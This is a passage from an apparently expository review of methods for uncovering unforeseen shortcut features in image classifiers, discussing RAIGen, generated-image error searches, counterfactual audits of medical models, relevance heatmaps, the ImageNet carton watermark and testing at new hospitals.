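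*AutoDebias* (2025) uses a vision-language model to examine the generated images directly, which should make it easier to find objects that nobody predicted from the caption, such as an umbrella. Its best reported result is detecting 98.7 per cent of the biases in one broad category. But people had first removed ambiguous images from the test, so the figure probably overstates how well the method would perform in everyday use. Examining images also can't reveal an attribute that none of them contains.

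Sreelatha, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *RAIGen*, look for rare attributes inside the generator. They feed its internal activity into a sparse autoencoder, a network that breaks the activity down into features, only a few of which are active at a time. RAIGen then scores each feature:

minority score = distinctiveness × (1 − frequency)

Frequency is the share of images in which the feature is active. Distinctiveness is how far those images differ, as measured by CLIP, from the average image for the same prompt. Both are rescaled from 0 to 1. A feature with a distinctiveness of 0.8 scores 0.76 if its frequency is 0.05, but only 0.32 if its frequency is 0.6. A language model then names a high-scoring feature based on the images that activate it most strongly.

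For "doctor", RAIGen found female doctors, which a person might have guessed, but also doctors in framed portraits and doctors with a medical chart behind them. The last two are more like the details a handwritten list leaves out. Testers can also add the rare attributes to their prompts to get a more even spread of images. When Sreelatha and colleagues did this with Stable Diffusion 1.4, a measure of unevenness fell from 0.50 to 0.22.

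But these attributes aren't very rare by the standards of a stress test. Two vision-language models labelled them as present in about 20 per cent of images on average. When 25 people also counted them in sets of ten images, the counts ranged from 0.7 per set for chief executives to 2.6 for sheriffs. At these rates, a batch of 16 would contain one to four examples. The rarest car in the experiment by Metzen and colleagues was at least 2,000 times rarer than an attribute that appears in 20 per cent of images.

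RAIGen's definition of a minority attribute also sets a limit. For a prompt c, an attribute a qualifies if

0 < P(a | c) ≤ (lowest probability of any other attribute) + ε

where ε is a small tolerance. The right-hand side restricts the search to the least common attributes. The left-hand side excludes any attribute that the generator never produces for that prompt, because, Sreelatha and colleagues argue, the generator doesn't represent it internally. That doesn't quite follow, since a generator that never adds a token to a chest X-ray might still draw one if asked. But they are clear that RAIGen can find only attributes the generator has already learned.

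In practice, the method will also miss many attributes with a tiny but positive probability, because a feature has to be active in at least one of the sampled images. At a rate of 0.0001, a sample of 1,000 images has about a 10 per cent chance of containing even one example. The method may also miss a small object, such as a token in the corner of a scan, because RAIGen uses only the autoencoder's broadest features and the object may not have one of its own. RAIGen leaves out finer features because they tended to split a concept into fragments.

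So RAIGen could help a tester whose generator occasionally draws tokens. If the generator learned only from scans without tokens, neither its pictures nor its internal features will contain one, and the tester will have to look elsewhere.

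## Searching for failures without a list of attributes

Prompts, captions and attribute lists all describe pictures in words, and Prabhu and colleagues acknowledge that some features are hard to express that way. Few people could describe the grain that a particular scanner leaves on an X-ray, for example. Generators also get spatial arrangements wrong even when the prompt is clear. In *Discovering Bugs in Vision Models using Off-the-shelf Image Generation and Captioning*, Wiles, Albuquerque and Gowal (2022) asked for a salt shaker with a slice of lemon on its side, and one picture had a lemon but no visible salt shaker.

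Wiles and colleagues also show a picture of a crayfish that a classifier took for a chain-link fence. A captioning model described the crayfish as orange, very detailed and facing the camera, with two antennae. None of these details explains the error. They say the reason is obvious to anyone who looks at the picture, but hard to express in a short caption.

### A signal that experts can't see

Some signals are even harder to find because nobody can see them. In *AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging*, Gichoya, Banerjee and colleagues (2022) trained classifiers to predict patients' self-reported race, mostly from chest X-rays. The classifiers did this very well, including on X-rays from collections they hadn't trained on, although radiologists tend to believe it is almost impossible.

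The researchers then tried to find out how. They measured success by AUC, which here is the chance that a classifier scores a random patient from a group higher than a random patient outside it. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and a perfect classifier has an AUC of 1.

| Information available to the classifier | AUC |
|---|---|
| Chest X-ray | 0.94 to 0.99 |
| Chest X-ray with the brightest areas clipped to remove bone | 0.94 to 0.96 |
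| Age, sex, disease and body build together | 0.65 at best |
| Disease labels alone | 0.61 at best |
| Body-mass index alone | 0.55 at best |

The signal didn't seem to be in any particular place either. The classifiers usually predicted almost as well from one ninth of the image as from the whole image. Gichoya and colleagues also filtered out the coarse structure until the radiologists on the team couldn't tell that they were looking at an X-ray, and the classifiers still performed well. But when they trained a classifier on data with an equal distribution of diseases, the AUC was only 0.75, so disease may matter more than the table suggests. They still couldn't isolate any feature that explained the predictions.

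The researchers had trained these classifiers to predict race. The experiments show that the images contain a signal for race that a pneumonia classifier could learn. They don't show that such a classifier uses it, and Gichoya and colleagues say that they did not establish any new disparities in performance. A tester could add "race" to the attribute vocabulary, but couldn't specify what the generator should draw or check by eye whether it had drawn it, so the validator would have to be another race classifier.

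*Confounders mediate AI prediction of demographics in medical imaging* (2022) reached a different conclusion using ultrasound videos of the heart. Its models predicted age and sex well, but predicted race less accurately and did worse at other institutions. The experiments suggested that the models were predicting race through known confounders, meaning other characteristics that differ between the groups. Both studies could be right, since a heart ultrasound and a chest X-ray contain different information. If confounders also explain part of the X-ray result, a tester could at least name the characteristics behind that part.

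### Collecting errors first and describing them afterwards

Wiles and colleagues reverse the usual order of a stress test. They use a prompt that names only the class, find the tested model's mistakes, and then try to describe what those mistakes have in common.

In one experiment, they tested a ResNet-50 classifier with the prompt "a realistic photograph of a fly (insect)". Their program keeps the pictures that the classifier gets wrong, sorts them by the wrong answer, and groups those that look alike. A captioning model describes each group in short sentences, such as "it is on a yellow flower". The caption is only a guess at the cause, so the program adds it to the original prompt, generates new pictures and checks whether

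P(error | fly, caption) > P(error | fly)

If the error rate does rise, the program tries each sentence separately and drops adjectives, which in this case left "it is on a flower". The table shows how often the classifier gave one particular wrong answer before and after the program added the phrase it had found:

| Class and wrong answer | Phrase found | Rate without phrase | Rate with phrase |
|---|---|---|---|
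| Fly, taken for a bee | it is on a flower | 0.0014% | 0.72% |
| Crayfish, taken for a chain-link fence | it is in a net | 0.00047% | 1.73% |
| Persian cat, taken for a snow leopard | the background is green | 0.00022% | 0.0032% |

Flowers made the model about 500 times more likely to mistake a fly for a bee, and the search found this without anyone suggesting flowers. It still had some human help, because Wiles and colleagues picked the three classes at random but chose by hand which wrong labels to look for, including bee.

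Most of ResNet-50's errors are probably genuine, although the generator could easily have drawn some bees instead of flies. Bees are common on flowers, and the generator drew the wrong object in 1.45 per cent of pictures even for unambiguous prompts, twice the 0.72 per cent in the table. But a more accurate classifier, ViT-B/8, answered "bee" for only 0.0027 per cent of the flies on flowers, and it should have recognised real bees if many of the pictures had shown them.

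In two other small sets of images, ResNet-50 also mistook flies for bees more often when the flies were on flowers. With images from another generator, DALL·E 2, it labelled 9 of 30 flies on flowers as bees, but none of 30 plain flies. With photographs from Google Image Search, it labelled 2 of 30 flies on flowers as bees, and again none of 30 plain flies.

Wiles and colleagues ran the search on 36 more pairs of classes. ResNet-50 often mistook a jeep parked in the snow for a snowplow, an error similar to the one with the small orange minivan. Few testers would have put airmail stripes on a list of attributes, but the search found that the model labelled almost 18 per cent of envelopes with red and blue stripes at the top and bottom as ambulances.

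Wiles and colleagues then collected up to 100 photographs for each prompt and tried five other ResNet-50s. The expected error appeared for only 6 of the 36 pairs. The researchers suggest that the others needed more photographs. This is plausible for very rare errors but less convincing for the envelopes, since at an 18 per cent error rate about 18 in 100 photographs should be misclassified as ambulances. The search engine may have returned envelopes without the right stripes, or the error may be specific to the original classifier or to generated pictures.

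### What it costs to wait for an error

For each row of the table, the researchers generated pictures until they had 20 misclassified ones. For flies, this took 1.4 million pictures with the plain prompt, but only about 2,800 when the prompt mentioned a flower. The three experiments needed more than 15 million pictures in total. At an assumed rate of one picture per second, generating them would take a single processor almost six months.

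Most of this cost comes from the generator's default distribution, because the search can learn only from what the generator happens to draw. The number of pictures needed is roughly

errors wanted / (share of pictures with the condition × error rate under that condition)

The figures for flies allow a rough estimate of the share of plain pictures that show a fly on a flower. If flowers that appear by chance have the same effect as flowers in the prompt, the share is at most about 1 in 500, because otherwise the plain prompt would have produced more bees. With a share of 0.002 and an error rate of 0.0072, collecting 20 errors takes 20 / (0.002 × 0.0072), or about 1.4 million pictures. A tester who already suspects flowers can make the share close to 1, which is why a good guess saves so much work.

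The search can also find a weak cause of failure and miss a stronger one. For Persian cats, it found the green background but missed snow. When the researchers tried snow themselves, the classifier labelled the cats "snow leopard" five times as often as with a green background, and its overall error rate rose to 8.15 per cent, compared with 0.64 per cent. The generator seldom draws a Persian cat in snow unless prompted to.

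The generator's default pictures are also easier to classify than real photographs. ResNet-50 misclassified 0.48 per cent of the generated flies but 8 per cent of the flies in the ImageNet test set. Wiles and colleagues suggest that the generator tends to produce typical, conservative pictures. If so, a search for errors among these pictures is sampling images that are less likely to cause them.

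A tester could first use RAIGen, the 2026 method that looks inside a generator for rarely drawn features, to find what the generator seldom draws with flies, and then prompt for each of those things by name. Suppose RAIGen found 100 rare features from 10,000 pictures of flies, and flowers were one of them. Testing each feature with 2,800 pictures would bring the total to 290,000, about a fifth of what the plain prompt needed. This is optimistic, because the attributes that Sreelatha and colleagues reported were around 100 times more common than flowers seem to be here.

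### Letting the tested model steer the generator

A tester with access to a model's internal calculations can use them to find changes to a picture that change the model's answer, rather than waiting for errors.

A simple version comes from Cohen, Blankemeier and Chaudhari (2023), in *Identifying Spurious Correlations using Counterfactual Alignment*. They use an autoencoder, a network that compresses an image into a set of numbers and then rebuilds the image from them. To lower the tested model's output, they change those numbers as follows:

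z′ = z − λ × ∂f(D(z)) / ∂z

Here z is the compressed image, D rebuilds the picture and f is the tested model's output. The last term is the gradient, the direction in which the output rises fastest, so subtracting it lowers the output. The program increases the step size λ until the output has fallen by 0.6 or begins to rise again.

Changing the pixels directly would be simpler, but it usually produces a faint pattern of noise that flips the tested model's answer without showing why. The autoencoder was trained on photographs of faces, so its output has to remain a plausible face. If the tested model relies on eyebrows, the eyebrows should visibly change.

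To identify the change automatically, Cohen and colleagues give the original and altered faces to 40 classifiers, each trained to recognise one attribute. For each classifier they calculate

relative change = change in that classifier's output / change in the tested model's output

A value near 1 means that the two outputs changed together, and a value near 0 means that the second hardly changed. To check the method, the researchers planted a shortcut by adding 0.3 times the score for "arched eyebrows" to the score of a smile classifier. For one face, the relative change for eyebrows rose from 0.01 to 0.97. The same method showed that a classifier for pointy noses also responds to arched eyebrows, a shortcut that nobody had planted.

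However, the 40 classifiers are themselves an attribute list. The search can alter a feature that isn't on the list, such as an earring, but the classifiers may not detect the change. A person comparing the two faces could still notice it, and two medical studies rely on people for this step.

### Five systems for detecting skin cancer

In *Dissection of medical AI reasoning processes via physician and generative-AI collaboration* (2023), DeGrave, Cai and colleagues audited five systems that judge whether a mark on the skin is malignant. Two were phone apps, and the others came from academic research or followed the design of a competition winner. The researchers tested each system on 20,260 close-ups taken through a dermatoscope (a magnifying instrument for skin) and on 889 ordinary clinical photographs.

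DeGrave and colleagues trained a separate generator for every combination of system and collection, ten in all. Each generator takes a photograph and a target score and produces an altered version of the photograph. This version should look real, receive roughly the target score from the system, and keep enough of the original for the generator to restore it. Earlier versions of the technique could also change things that the system ignores. The team modified the training to discourage this, so any difference between the original and the altered version should affect the score.

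The researchers made a "benign" and a "malignant" version of each photograph. Comparing these with each other, instead of with the original, prevents traces of the generator from being mistaken for findings. After a quality check, two dermatologists independently reviewed thousands of pairs without knowing which system had produced them. They recorded which image looked more like melanoma, then typed in any differences they noticed, with no fixed list to choose from.

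Many of the differences were reassuring. Darker pigmentation of the mark itself was the most common one for every system, and most of the systems treated it as a sign of melanoma, as dermatologists do. Some also responded to the number of colours or to irregular pigment patterns. (ModelDerm reversed the meaning of dark pigment in the dermatoscope images, a type of image it had never trained on.)

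Most of the unexpected findings concerned the surrounding skin. Two systems gave a more benign score when the skin had more visible grooves, and several responded to hair, brown spots or how pink the whole picture was. DeGrave and colleagues describe the effects of skin texture and colour balance as previously unreported. Pinkness differed in 42 per cent of the dermatoscope pairs for the competition-style system.

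Colour is easy to change without a generator, so as a separate check the researchers shifted the colour of all 20,260 dermatoscope images with ordinary software and ran the systems again. The DeepDerm system scored pinker images as more benign, while the phone app Scanoma scored them as more malignant, as the dermatologists' notes had suggested. This is the study's best evidence that the differences are real, but it covers only colour, because no existing software could reliably add skin grooves without changing anything else.

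The clinical pairs also revealed a possible bias that nobody had specified in advance. The surrounding skin was often darker in the malignant versions, especially for the competition-style system, which was trained only on images of light skin. The generated images can't show whether the cause is skin tone, lighting or both, because the generator may change them together.

How often the dermatologists noted a difference doesn't directly measure its importance, since a subtle change could have a large effect on the score. The quality check could also hide some dependencies, because it removed pairs in which the generator had failed to change the system's answer. If a system relies mainly on something the generator can't draw, the pairs made for it would fail this check.

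### Eyeliner, eyelids and exposure

The generators in the skin-cancer audit could alter several features at once, so a conspicuous change might distract people from a small one. In *Using generative AI to investigate medical imagery models and datasets*, Lang, Yaya-Stupp and colleagues (2023) separate the changes before anyone looks at them.

StylEx is a StyleGAN generator trained on the same images as the tested model. During training, it has to reproduce each image closely enough that the tested model gives the copy a similar score. This pushes it to represent whatever the model uses, including details too subtle to affect the image's general appearance. A program then adjusts the generator's internal settings one at a time, up and down, and keeps those that most often change the model's score by more than 0.15. For each of these settings, it makes images with the corresponding feature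 increased and decreased.

A panel of clinicians, social scientists and engineers then discussed what each feature was and why the model might use it. They examined models for eight tasks, using photographs of the outside of the eye, photographs of the retina, and chest X-rays. The table gives some of their findings:

| The model predicts | Feature that changes its score | The panel's interpretation |
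|---|---|---|
| Cataract | Spokes in the lens | Known sign |
| Smoking | Wider veins in the retina | Known association |
| Low haemoglobin | Thicker eyeliner | Confounder |
| Abnormal chest X-ray | Exposure of the image | Probably how hospitals take X-rays |
| High blood sugar | Paler edge of the eyelid | Possible new sign |
| Male sex | More visible blood vessels behind the retina | Opposite of earlier research |

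The eyeliner example shows why it helps to have several kinds of expert on the panel. Low haemoglobin is common among women of reproductive age, and eyeliner also raised the model's estimate that the patient was female. The panel therefore suspected that the model was using make-up as a clue to sex and age, and recommended correcting this before anyone used the model.

The exposure finding is the most similar to the metal token. Hospitals often use portable machines for patients who are too ill to move, and the quality of those X-rays varies more, so exposure may indicate how sick a patient is even without information from the lungs. Lang and colleagues are inconsistent about the direction of the effect, linking abnormal scores to underexposure in one place and to overexposure in another. Either way, exposure shouldn't be evidence of disease, and many testers would have left it off a list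 of attributes.

These explanations are still hypotheses. Lang and colleagues say that their method wasn't designed to establish causes, and they report no equivalent of the colour-shift test. The model for high blood sugar also performed fairly poorly, with an AUC of 0.70, so its use of pale eyelids is weak evidence for a new medical sign. That matters little to someone auditing the model, because a feature can change the model's answer even if it is medically meaningless.

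One of the eight tasks was to predict race from chest X-rays, which allows a comparison with the signal that Gichoya and colleagues couldn't locate. StylEx showed that the model responded to how visible the bones were, the volume of the upper lungs and the position of the collarbones. The panel considered the last two likely confounders, though the collarbones had the opposite effect to the one it expected. Bone visibility is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because Gichoya and colleagues still measured AUCs of about 0.95 after clipping the brightest parts of the image, though they acknowledge that some bone may have remained. StylEx can therefore identify parts of this signal, but it doesn't show how much remains unexplained.

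### What the generator must learn and a person must recognise

StylEx benefits from learning from the same images as the tested model. In an ordinary stress test, a correlation that both the generator and the model have learned can hide the shortcut. But in a search steered by the model's answers, the generator can add or remove a metal token because doing so changes the answer, even if nobody thought of tokens beforehand.

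This kind of search can only find features that the generator has learned. The generator may never learn a separate setting for a small object that appears in few images. DeGrave and colleagues warn that their audit offers little information about rare features, such as patches stuck to the skin. A generator might also learn the token and the signs of pneumonia as a single feature. Adding both at once would change the model's score, and a radiologist would probably notice the change in the lungs first.

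StyleGAN works best on standardised pictures, such as X-rays, and Lang and colleagues say that it can struggle when backgrounds, poses and distances vary. Diffusion models may cope better with variety, and researchers have started to steer them in a similar way. *Development and validation of an AI algorithm* (2025) uses the gradients of disease classifiers to edit images of the retina. The method can add signs of disease to a healthy eye while preserving the patient's blood vessels and optic disc. Experts judged the results realistic, although a realistic picture can still lack the feature that matters.

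Someone also has to recognise the difference once it appears. DeGrave and colleagues let their dermatologists write whatever they liked, but acknowledge that human habits of seeing could still keep them from noticing patterns specific to a machine. Lang and colleagues ran into this problem with some features, where the experts could see the image change in an animation but couldn't clearly describe or explain the change.

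With these methods, a person proposes an attribute at the end of the test instead of the beginning. This makes a shortcut easier to discover, because someone comparing two X-rays side by side only has to notice the token, not imagine it. They could still miss a shortcut, since a signal like the one Gichoya and colleagues studied might leave the two X-rays looking identical.

A change that nobody can name is still worth recording. With StylEx, the tester can apply the same change to hundreds of other images, measure how much the model's score moves, and report the result as an unexplained dependence. A colleague who knows the scanners may recognise the change later.

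## Looking for unforeseen shortcuts in real data and inside the model

Researchers found several well-known shortcuts without a generator, by studying how a model handled real images. They usually had not suspected the feature beforehand.

### The tag on the horses

Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019), in *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn*, compared a neural network with an older kind of classifier based on Fisher vectors. (Clever Hans was a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was watching its trainer's reactions.) On PASCAL VOC 2007, a collection of 9,963 photographs showing 20 kinds of object, the two classifiers recognised horses about equally well, with scores of 81.6 and 80.5 out of 100.

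To see what each answer depended on, the researchers used layer-wise relevance propagation, which divides a classifier's output among the pixels of the image:

R₁ + R₂ + … + Rₙ = f(x)

Here f(x) is the output for image x, and each R is one pixel's share of that output. The method works backwards through the model and splits each unit's share among its inputs in proportion to what they contributed. If a unit has a share of 8 and received 3 from one input and 1 from another, those inputs get 6 and 2. Plotting the pixels' shares gives a heatmap.

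The neural network's heatmaps highlighted the horse and rider, while the Fisher vector model's heatmaps highlighted the lower left corner, where about a fifth of the horse photographs carry a copyright tag. The Fisher vector model no longer recognised the horse when the researchers removed the tag from a photograph, and it changed its answer to "horse" when they pasted the tag onto a picture of a sports car.

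The shortcut was hard to detect from the scores. Across all 20 classes, the older model was 12 points behind the network on average. The 1-point gap on horses looks suspicious in hindsight, but the older model also matched the network on sofas and scored slightly higher on chairs.

A synthetic test of the time would almost certainly have missed the tag. People had used the collection as a benchmark for years without noticing the tag, so it was unlikely to be on anyone's list of attributes to test. The GANs that Bau and colleagues studied that year also couldn't have drawn it on request, because they took no prompts. That was a smaller problem, since ordinary software can paste a tag onto a photograph.

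A language model today might well suggest copyright tags, partly because people have written so much about these horses. Famous shortcuts are therefore a poor test of whether one can foresee new shortcuts.

### Sorting thousands of heatmaps

Reading heatmaps one at a time is slow, and people can easily miss what they show. In the user study by Adebayo and colleagues, explanations of this general kind didn't help participants who hadn't been warned. Comparing two models on the same photographs probably made the odd corner easier to notice.

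Lapuschkin and colleagues automated part of the work with a method called SpRAy. It makes a heatmap for every image in a class, shrinks the heatmaps to the same size, and links each one to those most similar to it. It then groups heatmaps that have many links to each other and few to the rest. A measure of how clearly the groups separate shows which classes to inspect, and a person examines the groups.

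For horses, SpRAy sorted the heatmaps into four groups: a horse with its rider, a tag in an upright photograph, hurdles and other riding equipment, and a tag in a wide photograph. Someone checking the model could look at these four groups instead of hundreds of individual heatmaps.

SpRAy also found a shortcut in the neural network, which had seemed the sounder of the two models. The network accepts only square images, so the software filled the gaps around non-square photographs by repeating the pixels at the border. The filling around aeroplanes was mostly plain blue, and the network used it to recognise them. Changing the filling strongly affected the network's output. The researchers had already looked through heatmaps for all 20 classes by hand and missed this shortcut, which is the best evidence that grouping the heatmaps helps.

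A synthetic test could easily miss the filling even if it generated thousands of aeroplanes. Many generators produce square pictures, such as the 512-by-512-pixel minivans in the experiment by Metzen and colleagues. Square pictures need no filling, so the cue would never reach the tested model.

SpRAy can also miss shortcuts. Hinns and Martens (2024), in *Exposing Image Classifier Shortcuts with Counterfactual Frequency (CoF) Tables*, point out that it relies on the shortcut appearing in a consistent position. This is probably why the horse tag fell into two groups, and a tag that moved around the picture might not form a group. A heatmap also shows where the important pixels are, but not whether their colour, texture or meaning matters. It may show nothing recognisable if the shortcut is the exposure of an X-ray, which affects the whole image.

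Hinns and Martens instead divide each image into named parts, edit one part at a time, and count how often editing each kind of part changes the model's answer. In a simple test, they gave each handwritten digit from 0 to 9 its own background colour and trained a classifier on these images. For every digit, all the edits that changed the answer were to the background. This method doesn't depend on position, but it again relies on a list of attributes. A standard segmentation model trained on the COCO collection has 133 labels, which don't include "watermark".

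### The watermark on the cartons

Many of ImageNet's training photographs of cartons have a watermark across the middle, a line of Chinese characters naming a carton factory or its contact person. In *A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma*, Li, Evtimov and colleagues (2022) used heatmaps to show that ResNet-50 relies on this watermark to recognise cartons.

None of the carton photographs in ImageNet's validation set, which researchers use for testing, has the watermark. ResNet-50 recognised only 48 per cent of them, compared with 76 per cent of validation images overall. Ordinary testing hinted at the problem because the watermark happened to be missing from the test photographs, but with 1,000 classes, a tester could easily blame one low score on a difficult class. Heatmaps of the validation cartons couldn't have shown the watermark, so heatmaps of training images are worth making too.

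Li and colleagues then used ordinary software to lay similar characters over every validation image. ResNet-50's overall accuracy fell from 76.1 to 49.4 per cent, while its accuracy on cartons rose by 40 points. Across the models in their main comparison, overall accuracy fell by an average of 10.7 points. Versions of CLIP lost 3.6 to 4.9 points, but their accuracy on cartons also rose. One of the web collections used to train CLIP models also contains watermarked cartons.

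By late 2022, a tester could have asked Stable Diffusion for watermarked photographs, and the horse tag was a good reason to do so. But the result would have depended heavily on what the watermark looked like. Li and colleagues tried several texts on ResNet-50:

| Text laid over the photographs | Fall in overall accuracy | Rise in carton accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| "Shortcut", three times, in Chinese | 26.6 points | 40 points |
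| "Shortcut", twice, in Korean | 12.3 points | 34 points |
| "Shortcut", in English | 6.4 points | 8 points |
| "One two three four five six", in Chinese | 6.1 points | 22 points |
| "Shortcut", in Japanese | 2.7 points | 18 points |

They suggest that text has more effect the more it resembles the original watermark, particularly if it uses complex Chinese characters. A tester who put "watermark" on the list and got English lettering would have seen only about a quarter of the fall in accuracy. Even with a render rate of 100 per cent for "watermark", the test would have badly understated the problem.

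### Failures at another hospital

The pneumonia classifier's reliance on metal tokens came to light when the classifier did badly on scans from new hospitals. This only required the link between tokens and pneumonia to be different at those hospitals, so nobody had to propose the token, draw it or even see it.

There is also a theoretical reason to use data from elsewhere. *Peel, Don't Whack* (2026) cites a proof that training data alone is not enough to identify shortcuts in general, because two causal explanations can fit the same data but imply that different features are reliable. If tokens and diseased lungs always appear together, nobody can tell from the scans alone which one a classifier should use. Researchers can find out from scans taken at a hospital where one sometimes appears without the other, or from a radiographer who knows what the tokens are for.

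A model may do poorly at a new hospital because it relied on a shortcut, because the patients are different, or because the doctors label scans differently. To check for a shortcut, the next step is to change the suspected feature and leave the rest of the scan alone. Li and colleagues mention an earlier study of this kind, in which models for diagnosing COVID-19 became much worse when cues such as hospital tags were removed.

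This method also misses any shortcut that works everywhere. The classifiers that predicted patients' race from X-rays also worked on collections they hadn't trained on, so a model that relied on the same signal might pass a test at another hospital.

Sometimes a tester already has data from several sources and only has to separate the results to find errors that the overall score could hide. Kauffmann, Dippel and colleagues (2024), in *The Clever Hans Effect in Unsupervised Learning*, combined 2,597 chest X-rays without COVID-19 from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) with 535 X-rays from a public collection on GitHub, which included the COVID-19 cases. Their classifier reached 88.6 per cent accuracy, averaged over patients with and without the disease. It got all the NIH scans right but wrongly reported COVID-19 in 40 per cent of the GitHub patients who didn't have it.

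To find the cause, Kauffmann and colleagues examined PubMedCLIP, the medical image model underneath the classifier, which turns each scan into a vector. They used BiLRP, a method that divides the similarity between two images' vectors among pairs of features, one from each image. Pairs of scans from patients with COVID-19 came out as similar partly because both scans had writing on them. This plausibly explains the false alarms, although the main illustration uses only two pairs of scans.

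A radiographer could well have suggested writing as an attribute. Drawing the right writing would have been harder, because the text mattered so much for cartons, but a tester could erase the writing from real scans instead.

### Models trained without labels

PubMedCLIP was trained on a large collection of scans without diagnostic labels. Other developers can build classifiers on such a model, so a shortcut in it can end up in all of them. Testers can use BiLRP without diagnoses or information about where the scans came from, so they can examine the shared model before anyone builds on it.

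Kauffmann and colleagues also compared three general-purpose models, CLIP, SimCLR and Barlow Twins, on ordinary photographs. For two pictures of garbage trucks, CLIP's similarity score depended on a logo in the corner, while the other two models' scores depended on the truck. Adding a logo to every photograph lowered the accuracy of a truck classifier built on CLIP from 85.0 to 80.5 per cent. With pictures of fish, all three models relied on the people in the photographs and not on the fish.

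Kauffmann and colleagues conclude that shortcuts come from the training method as well as the data, because models can treat the same photographs very differently. For instance, words that appear in a picture often help CLIP match the picture with its caption. Comparing different types of models on the same images, as with the horses, can expose a shortcut that would be hard to notice in one model alone.

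Their factory example is even less like anything a prompt could describe. The program D2Neighbors looks for defective products by measuring how much a picture's pixels differ from those of normal products. A heatmap analysis showed that part of its score came from very fine detail in the background. Kauffmann and colleagues then switched to image-shrinking software that smooths the pictures properly. Although the pictures were now better, the share of defects the program missed rose from 4 to 26 per cent.

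A tester would have no reason to mention a resizing method in a prompt, and a generated picture may go through different software anyway. But the tester can run the original photographs through a second resizing program in minutes.

### Grouping errors and searching for real photographs

Domino, a method that Eyuboglu, Varma and colleagues published in 2022, starts from the tested model's mistakes on labelled images. According to Metzen and colleagues, it uses CLIP's vectors to find groups of images that share a recognisable feature and that the model tends to get wrong, then describes each group in words. It resembles the search that Wiles and colleagues ran for flies and bees, but uses real images instead of generated ones.

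This works best when the presence of something causes the mistake, as a flower can for a fly. A shortcut often helps the model give the right answer on the available images, and then it won't show up among the errors. Photographs of tagged horses would mostly be among the correct answers. The errors would include untagged horses, but these would just look like ordinary horses. The cartons have the same problem, because the photographs that ResNet-50 got wrong had no watermark.

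AdaVision, which Gao, Ilharco and colleagues introduced the same year, uses CLIP to retrieve real photographs from LAION-5B, a collection of about five billion images from the web. A person adapts the queries to find where the model being tested fails, and can confirm that each photograph shows the right object. Metzen and colleagues acknowledge that their own method has no reliable way to check this, but they object that because AdaVision needs a person, it takes a lot of work to repeat regularly or for many models.

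A person still has to think of the queries, but the photographs can suggest new ones. Someone who searches for minivans in snow may notice roof boxes and search for those next.

Both methods use CLIP, so they may also share its biases. If CLIP's vectors for fish photographs mostly reflect the people in the photographs, Domino could group a fish classifier's errors by those people and miss a pattern in the fish. CLIP's sensitivity to writing, however, could make its vectors quite good for grouping watermarked images.

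### Sixteen real minivans

Metzen and colleagues used a similar search to check the small orange minivan. They searched LAION-5B with CLIP for photographs that matched the prompt, then filtered the results by hand until they had 16. The table shows how often two of the classifiers labelled the minivans as snowplows:

| Classifier | Generated images | Real photographs | 95% interval for real photographs |
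|---|---|---|---|
| ConvNeXt-B | 1% | 6 of 16 (38%) | 15 to 65% |
| VGG16 | 25% | 8 of 16 (50%) | 25 to 75% |

ConvNeXt-B looked almost immune to the problem and far better than VGG16 on the generated images, but it made only two fewer mistakes than VGG16 on the real photographs. A developer who chose it for its result on generated images might have gained very little.

Chance alone can't explain the difference for ConvNeXt-B. If its true error rate on these photographs were 1 per cent, the probability of six or more mistakes in 16 would be less than 1 in 100 million. The generated images may therefore understate the failure considerably.

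The viewpoint may be one reason. The prompt asked for a rear view, but Metzen and colleagues note that the generated minivans VGG16 got wrong were a mix of side and rear views. A side view may show that the vehicle has no plough, which would make the picture easier to classify. The result also fits Wiles and colleagues' earlier finding that ResNet-50 made far fewer mistakes on generated flies than on real ones.

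But the intervals in the table allow only for chance, and how the photographs were selected may matter more. CLIP ranks photographs by how well they match the text, so the top-ranked ones may be unusually orange or unusually snowy. Metzen and colleagues describe the filtering only as manual, and a slightly different rule could have changed several of the 16. They also give no figure for ordinary minivans retrieved in the same way. If ConvNeXt-B often mislabels those too, the cause may be web photographs more than orange paint and snow.

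A better check would compare the classifier's error rates on about 100 photographs that match the prompt and about 100 of ordinary minivans. That is enough, by the usual statistical standard, to distinguish a rate of 10 per cent from one of 1 per cent. Someone who hasn't seen the classifier's answers should choose the photographs, using a rule written in advance. But it may be difficult to find 100 photographs of small orange minivans in snowy forests.

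### What real photographs lack

That difficulty is the main argument for using a generator. As Metzen and colleagues point out, methods such as Domino need labelled examples of the rare images on which classifiers tend to fail. Suppose that 1 in 10,000 photographs of minivans shows a small orange one from behind in a snowy forest, and that a classifier gets 30 per cent of those wrong, as ViT-B/16 did with the generated images. Collecting 20 such errors would take

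20 / (0.0001 × 0.3) ≈ 667,000 photographs of minivans

A generator can produce the same number of errors from about 70 images once someone has written the prompt.

This is a strong argument for conditions that are rare in the training data, but many shortcuts are common there. The copyright tag was on a fifth of the horse photographs, and many of the training cartons had the watermark. Real data contained plenty of examples, and what was missing was someone who had noticed them. The methods therefore cover different gaps:

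| Method | What it can find | What it tends to miss |
|---|---|---|
| Grouping heatmaps | Marks in a steady position, such as the horse tag | Signals spread across the image, such as exposure |
| Grouping errors on labelled images | Features that cause mistakes when present | Shortcuts that still give the right answer |
| Searching a large collection, with a person steering | Uncommon conditions that someone has photographed | Features that are hard to put into words |
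| Testing at new sites | Shortcuts that stop working there, even invisible ones | Shortcuts that work everywhere |
| Synthetic stress test | Rare combinations that someone can name | Features that nobody names or the generator can't draw |

Relevance propagation needs access to the model's internal calculations, while testing at a new site needs only the model's answers and labelled data. For a medical classifier, I would start by testing at a new site, because this can reveal a problem without anyone having to guess what it is. Heatmaps and edited scans can then help identify the cause.

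### Adding a finding to the next list

A tester who finds a shortcut in real data can add it to the attribute vocabulary for later tests. The entry should describe the feature precisely, because "a line of white Chinese characters across the centre" leads to a very different test from "a watermark". Saving a few of the original images also helps, because people can then compare the generator's version with the real feature.

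The tester should then confirm the shortcut on images not used to find it, preferably by adding the feature to some and removing it from others. Lapuschkin and colleagues did both with the horse tag. If ordinary software can make the change, the tester doesn't need a generator for this feature, and every test image will contain it.

A single finding can also suggest a whole category. The horse tag, the carton watermark, the metal token, the writing on the COVID-19 scans, the filling around the aeroplanes and the resizing method all come from how people collected, marked or processed the images, not from the scene itself, which is what prompts and captions usually describe. These cases may make such shortcuts seem more common than they are, since heatmaps are particularly good at exposing marks in a fixed place. Even so, "traces of collection and processing" deserves its own heading on the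 list.

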